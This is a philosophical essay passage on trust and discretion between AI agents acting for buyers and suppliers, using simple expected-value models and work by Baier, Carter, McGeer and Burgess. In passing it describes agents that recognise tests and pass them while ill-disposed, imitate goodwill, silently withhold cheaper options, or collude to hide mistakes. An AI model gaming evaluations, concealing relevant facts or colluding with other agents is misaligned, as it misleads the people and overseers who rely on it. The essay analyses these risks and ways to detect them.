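A simple model with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Something unforeseen arises in 10 per cent of tasks. In those tasks, a well-disposed counterpart with discretion gains the buyer 10, while an ill-disposed one costs it 40. A counterpart without discretion does only what the parties agreed, so the buyer gains and loses nothing extra. If p is the chance that a counterpart is well disposed, the average value of discretion per task is

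0.1 × (10p − 40(1 − p)).

This is positive only if p is greater than 0.8. The threshold is high because an ill-disposed counterpart does four times as much harm as a well-disposed one does good. If surprises were rarer, less would be at stake, but the threshold would be the same.

When p is 0.7, the buyer's agent would lose an average of 0.5 a task by giving every counterpart discretion, so it gives discretion to none. If it could tell perfectly which counterparts would use discretion well, it would give discretion only to those seven in ten and gain an average of 0.7 a task. It misses this gain because it cannot tell the counterparts apart.

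An imperfect test would recover some of this. If 90 per cent of well-disposed counterparts and 20 per cent of ill-disposed ones pass, giving discretion only to those that pass is worth

0.1 × (0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 40) = 0.39

a task. A counterpart that passes is well disposed with a probability of about 91 per cent. But if 52.5 per cent of the ill-disposed counterparts passed, that probability would fall to exactly 80 per cent and the test would be worthless. Models that recognise tests could easily cause this. If ill-disposed counterparts pass every test they recognise and one in five of the others, they need to recognise only about 41 per cent of tests to make the test worthless.

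The best reply is that the buyer can limit the damage instead of assessing the counterpart, for example by capping what the supplier's agent may spend. If a cap reduced the worst loss from 40 to 10, giving discretion would be worthwhile whenever p was above 0.5. With p at 0.7, the buyer could then give every counterpart discretion and do slightly better than with the test.

| What the buyer's agent does when p is 0.7 | Average gain per task |
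|---|---|
| Gives every counterpart discretion | −0.50 |
| Gives no counterpart discretion | 0 |
| Gives discretion to those that pass the test | 0.39 |
| Gives every counterpart discretion, with losses capped at 10 | 0.40 |
| Uses both the test and the cap | 0.57 |
| Recognises every disposition | 0.70 |

In the table, a cap leaves the help unchanged, but in practice a tight spending limit would also rule out some expensive but sensible rescues. Caps also work better against financial losses than against other harms. For example, a spending limit would not stop a counterpart from approving a cheap bracket that rusts through within a year.

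The supplier's agent could also ask before doing anything unusual. This works if there is time and the agent describes the problem honestly, but the buyer still depends on the agent to raise the matter. If the agent notices that cheaper brackets would do and says nothing, the buyer loses money even though it gave the agent no discretion over spending.

### Whether only a prediction is missing

This model does not require goodwill, because p could be the chance that a counterpart will behave well in unforeseen cases, whatever the reason. A buyer's agent that could forecast this behaviour perfectly would gain the full 0.7 per task even if its counterparts were machines incapable of goodwill. One can therefore object that the agent lacks only information about future behaviour, and that talk of goodwill adds nothing.

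A defender of goodwill can reply that such a forecast needs more than a record of how the counterpart behaved in past cases. The forecaster also needs some reason to think the behaviour will continue in a case that nobody has imagined.

Two suppliers' agents might each have pointed out every mistake in 300 orders. The first works through a list of forty kinds of mistake that its developer told it to report. The second gives weight to what a mistake would cost the buyer. A forecast based only on their records would be the same for both. But when a kind of mistake that isn't on the list occurs, only the second agent is likely to mention it, and someone who knew why each agent had been frank could have predicted this.

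Motives other than goodwill give us reason to expect good behaviour in fewer situations. The interest in future dealings that Hardin describes is a reason to expect it only where the buyer would notice bad behaviour, and a commitment is a reason to expect only what it covers. Goodwill is a reason to expect help even when no commitment covers the case and nobody would notice if the help never came, which is true of many unforeseen cases.

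The objector can accept all this and say that the second agent's disposition is just one more piece of information. If goodwill is only a stable disposition of this kind, the objector and the defender are both right. They would tell the buyer's agent to look for evidence of the same disposition, and they disagree only about what to call it.

If goodwill also requires feeling, a real disagreement remains. The objector then has the better case on unspecified help, because an agent with the same disposition but no feelings would be just as helpful. But a forecast predicts only what a counterpart will do, so it cannot settle whether a failure wrongs anyone.

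### Telling malice from error

Baier noted that lasting trust requires a readiness to forgive. Strictly speaking, people excuse an honest mistake and forgive a wrong, so they need some idea of which they are dealing with.

An agent that can't tell may give up good partners. Suppose that nine in ten counterparts are well disposed and get one order in twenty wrong by accident. The others get one order in four wrong, by accident or on purpose. The buyer's agent starts with p at 0.9, so under the earlier model it gives a new counterpart discretion. After one bad order, p falls to

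(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.25),

or about 0.64, and the agent withdraws it. Yet 64 per cent of the counterparts it treats this way were well disposed and made an honest mistake.

The buyer's agent can correct some of these decisions without learning anything about motives. Each good order raises p again, and after four in a row it is back above 0.8. A good record can therefore partly substitute for forgiveness, although slowly. This works badly if ill-disposed counterparts cheat only when they expect to escape notice, because a run of apparently good orders is then weak evidence.

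Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, treats intent as irrelevant. He uses promise theory, which describes systems of people, software or even cells as agents that can each make promises only about their own behaviour. He argues that because no agent can compel another, an agent that depends on a promise should plan for the possibility that it will be broken. If the agent's only supplier fails, he blames the agent's own policy, because it could have arranged a second supplier. He considers whether the failure came from good or bad intent to be a human assessment that can be formalised only as a norm or in law.

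He also expects honest failures, because agents interpret words in light of their own circumstances and can misunderstand each other even when both act in good faith. This can happen between two copies of the same language model, since each works from its own context.

A second supplier protects the manufacturer whether the first is careless or dishonest, but the manufacturer still has to decide what to do about the first supplier. If the supplier's agent misunderstood the description of a nut, the two agents can agree on a clearer one. That won't help if the supplier's agent understood the description and sent a cheaper nut anyway. Burgess's observation about misunderstanding is therefore a reason to want to know what went wrong.

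This could be easier to find out with software than with people. Nobody can rerun a human bookkeeper's decision to see whether he would have made the same mistake with nothing to gain. But if the supplier has kept the model and everything its agent read, an independent evaluator could rerun the order many times, changing only the prices so that the correct nut became the more profitable one. If the mistake then disappeared, it was probably not an accident. If the agent still chose the wrong nut, confusion would be the more likely explanation.

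Either the supplier would have to cooperate, or the buyer would have to make keeping these records a condition of the order. Attestation gives no evidence of goodwill beforehand, but it could help distinguish malice from error afterwards by showing that the evaluator was testing the same program that had handled the order. This loss seems easier to reduce than the others, at least when the supplier has agreed to an investigation.

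### Trust that makes people more trustworthy

Therapeutic trust is trust meant to make its recipient more trustworthy, an idea philosophers often trace to Horsburgh's *The Ethics of Trust* (1960). Carter's *Therapeutic trust* (2022) gives the example of someone who needs her house and pets looked after for a weekend. She could ask a reliable friend, but she asks her sixteen-year-old nephew, who has no record of responsibility, because she hopes the experience will make him more dependable.

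This could work through the desire for esteem that Pettit describes, if the nephew wants to keep his aunt's good opinion. But if she asks him only because she plans to exploit this desire, it is doubtful that she trusts him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a plan rules out trust on any account that requires her to rely on a motive other than self-interest.

*Trust, hope and empowerment* (McGeer, 2008) gives hope the central role. When the aunt hopes that her nephew will prove responsible, she shows him a better picture of himself, "in the fullness of" his potential, which he may try to live up to. Her trust might oblige him more because she has so little evidence for it. If others use someone for an errand merely because his habits are predictable, he has no similar reason to avoid disappointing them.

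Hieronymi would say that the aunt entrusts the house to her nephew without fully trusting him, because she does not believe he will look after it. The nephew could reasonably complain, "But you don't really trust me." Carter answers that the nephew could just as reasonably be grateful to her for trusting him without that belief. Carter also questions Hieronymi's argument that a betrayal is worse when the person betrayed had more confidence. He says that completely irrational confidence may make a betrayal hurt more, but does not make it worse.

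McGeer goes further and holds that trust is more substantial when the evidence does not support it. She thinks such trust can still be rational in the ordinary sense of being likely to prove correct. If the nephew tends to respond to hope, his aunt's trust makes him more likely to do what she hopes he will do. Her trust then helps justify itself, but only if she is right that he will respond.

Carter adds that people can be better or worse at therapeutic trust, and that having a therapeutic purpose does not always make trusting someone a good choice. The purpose does not have to be kind, either. In one of his examples, a chief executive gives a junior employee far too much responsibility because he hopes the resulting trust will lead to a romance. He knows that she cannot reasonably be expected to succeed. Carter uses the case against Jones's 2004 view that therapeutic trust involves thinking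 the other person ought to do what one trusts them to do.

Therapeutic trust means trusting someone whose trustworthiness is in doubt, so the buyer's agent can offer it without first establishing that its counterpart has goodwill. However, the counterpart must be able to change in response to trust. Developers normally keep a language model's weights fixed while it is in use, but a message such as "I am counting on you" might still make the model more careful for the rest of a conversation. An agent with a lasting memory might be more careful with the next order too, though the effect would probably disappear if someone erased that memory.

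In the earlier model, a buyer who gives discretion when p is 0.7 loses 0.5 a task. If twenty such tasks raised p to 0.9, the buyer would then gain 0.5 a task by giving discretion, and would break even after another twenty. If the counterpart did not change, the buyer would keep losing 0.5 a task.

Developers can retrain a model and test it before anyone depends on it, so it seems nobody has to risk a shipment to improve the model's own character. But a developer whose customer is the supplier may have little reason to make the model more considerate towards buyers, and the buyer cannot retrain it.

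The buyer may have more influence over the people who write the agent's instructions. If the manufacturer gives the supplier some discretion, the supplier's sales director may respond by telling her agent to mention cheaper parts. The therapeutic trust would then be between people, expressed through their agents.

Carter counts insurance as compatible with therapeutic trust, so the manufacturer could insure its order with a third party and still trust the supplier therapeutically. A deposit from the supplier is a less clear case. It also compensates the manufacturer, but it gives the supplier a financial reason to behave, which makes it harder for either side to tell whether trust had any effect.

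### Who has been wronged

A failure can be a betrayal, in Baier's sense, only if there is someone it could wrong. If the supplier's agent notices that cheaper brackets would do and says nothing, the manufacturer overpays by $650. The agent's silence probably does not wrong the buyer's agent, which was spending someone else's money and may have no interests of its own.

The people the buyer's agent acts for do have interests, and they may be the only ones with standing to complain. On Hawley's account, they could trust the supplier to keep a promise it made only to their agent.

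People who cannot assess goodwill still have this standing, because they can be betrayed by someone whose motives they never understood, but they are left unsure whether they have been wronged. Relying only on guarantees may weaken their complaint more directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Daniel Friedrich and Nicholas Southwood's view that making a promise involves inviting someone to trust you to do something. A buyer that tells the supplier it is counting only on the deposit seems to decline that invitation. If the supplier breaks the agreement and forfeits the deposit, it can say that the buyer has received what it was counting on.

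The natural reply is that people keep their moral and legal claims whatever their agents rely on. Someone who pays a deposit still has no right to commit fraud. If the sales director told her agent to conceal the cheaper brackets from anyone who asked, the manufacturer's staff could resent her for deceiving them, even if their own agent held a deposit and verified every signature.

This answers the objection when a person made the decision. But the agent may have kept quiet because of a tendency it acquired in training, which no one intended or was careless in failing to foresee. A court might still make the supplier pay, but the manufacturer's staff would have no one to resent. If a human sales engineer had kept quiet, they could ask her why, and her answer would affect what they thought of her. A better forecast might have saved the manufacturer the $650, but it would not have given the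 staff anyone to hold responsible for the silence.

How much this loss matters depends on what people want from the interaction. A manufacturer buying nuts may be content with compensation, but someone whose agent has shared her medical history with another agent may want to know that somebody wronged her and is sorry for it.

### The case for relying on guarantees

Guarantees also prevent harms that trust makes possible, because a safeguard such as a locked deposit does not depend on how friendly the counterpart seems. Baier called trust an invitation to confidence tricksters and terrorists, and remarked that criminals, rather than moral philosophers, had been the experts on its different forms. A language model can produce friendly messages very easily. If 90 per cent of ill-disposed counterparts passed the buyer's test by imitating goodwill, the same proportion as well-disposed ones, a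 buyer who acted on the results would lose 0.45 a task.

Guarantees are particularly useful between strangers, and Reid and colleagues expect organisations' agents to deal with unknown counterparties more and more. A new supplier has no record from which to infer its disposition, but it can prove who it is and which program it is running. Relying on such proof may also be fairer than judging whom to trust, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that social stereotypes often influence those judgments, while the test for a valid signature is the same whoever holds the key. Requiring a deposit is less equal treatment, because a small firm may find it harder to tie up the money.

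Goodwill between agents can also harm the people they work for. Baier observed that exploitation and conspiracy thrive on trust as much as justice and fellowship do. A buyer's agent that cared too much about the supplier might accept an inflated price, and two friendly agents might agree to hide each other's mistakes. The buyer may therefore prefer its agent to demand proof rather than rely on goodwill.

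Burgess makes a more general argument for treating trust as a practical tool. He calls its morality "something of a smokescreen for its pragmatic function", which is to save the work of monitoring. On his account, a receiver first uses what it knows of a sender's record and reputation to decide whether to deal with it. It then decides how often to check that the sender is keeping its promises. He gives the rate of checking as

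v = √(2(V_R − V_S − risk)/ρ),

where V_S is the receiver's estimate of how well the sender will keep its promise, V_R is a comparable estimate of the receiver's own effort in accepting it, and ρ represents how involved the receiver is. With ρ at 2 and a gap of 9 between V_R and V_S, a receiver that accepts no risk checks at a rate of 3. If it accepts a risk of 5, the rate falls to 2. If the gap is no larger than the risk it accepts, it does not check at all. The formula is modelled on kinetic energy in physics and its units are arbitrary, so it illustrates how trust could save work but does not tell a buyer's agent how many checks to buy.

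Burgess points out that machines can check one another at an effectively limitless rate, though an agent that runs on a battery has more reason to economise than one in a data centre. If checking takes almost no effort, trust saves very little. But the work grows quickly with the number of parties. He calculates that the work needed for fully assured delivery rises with the square of the number of intermediaries. Where there is very little trust, every agent has to make promises to every other, which means 10 pairs for five agents and 190 for twenty. He thinks people often choose to trust because keeping track of all this becomes too much.

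This is a good account of one thing that trust does, but it does not show that the morality is a smokescreen. People can avoid checking on others only if those others behave well when nobody is looking. If they do so partly because they would be ashamed to betray someone, the moral attitude helps make this possible. Burgess himself says that agents are more likely to keep to constraints they have accepted voluntarily than to those that others impose on them.

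Burgess's account also concerns whether agents keep their promises, and the supplier's agent never promised to look for cheaper brackets. He recognises that people leave a great deal unsaid because it is "simply understood" how others will behave, and that this exposes them to exploitation. More frequent checks would not help the buyer, because its agent could confirm that every bracket had arrived on time and matched the order without learning that the zinc-plated ones would have been good enough.
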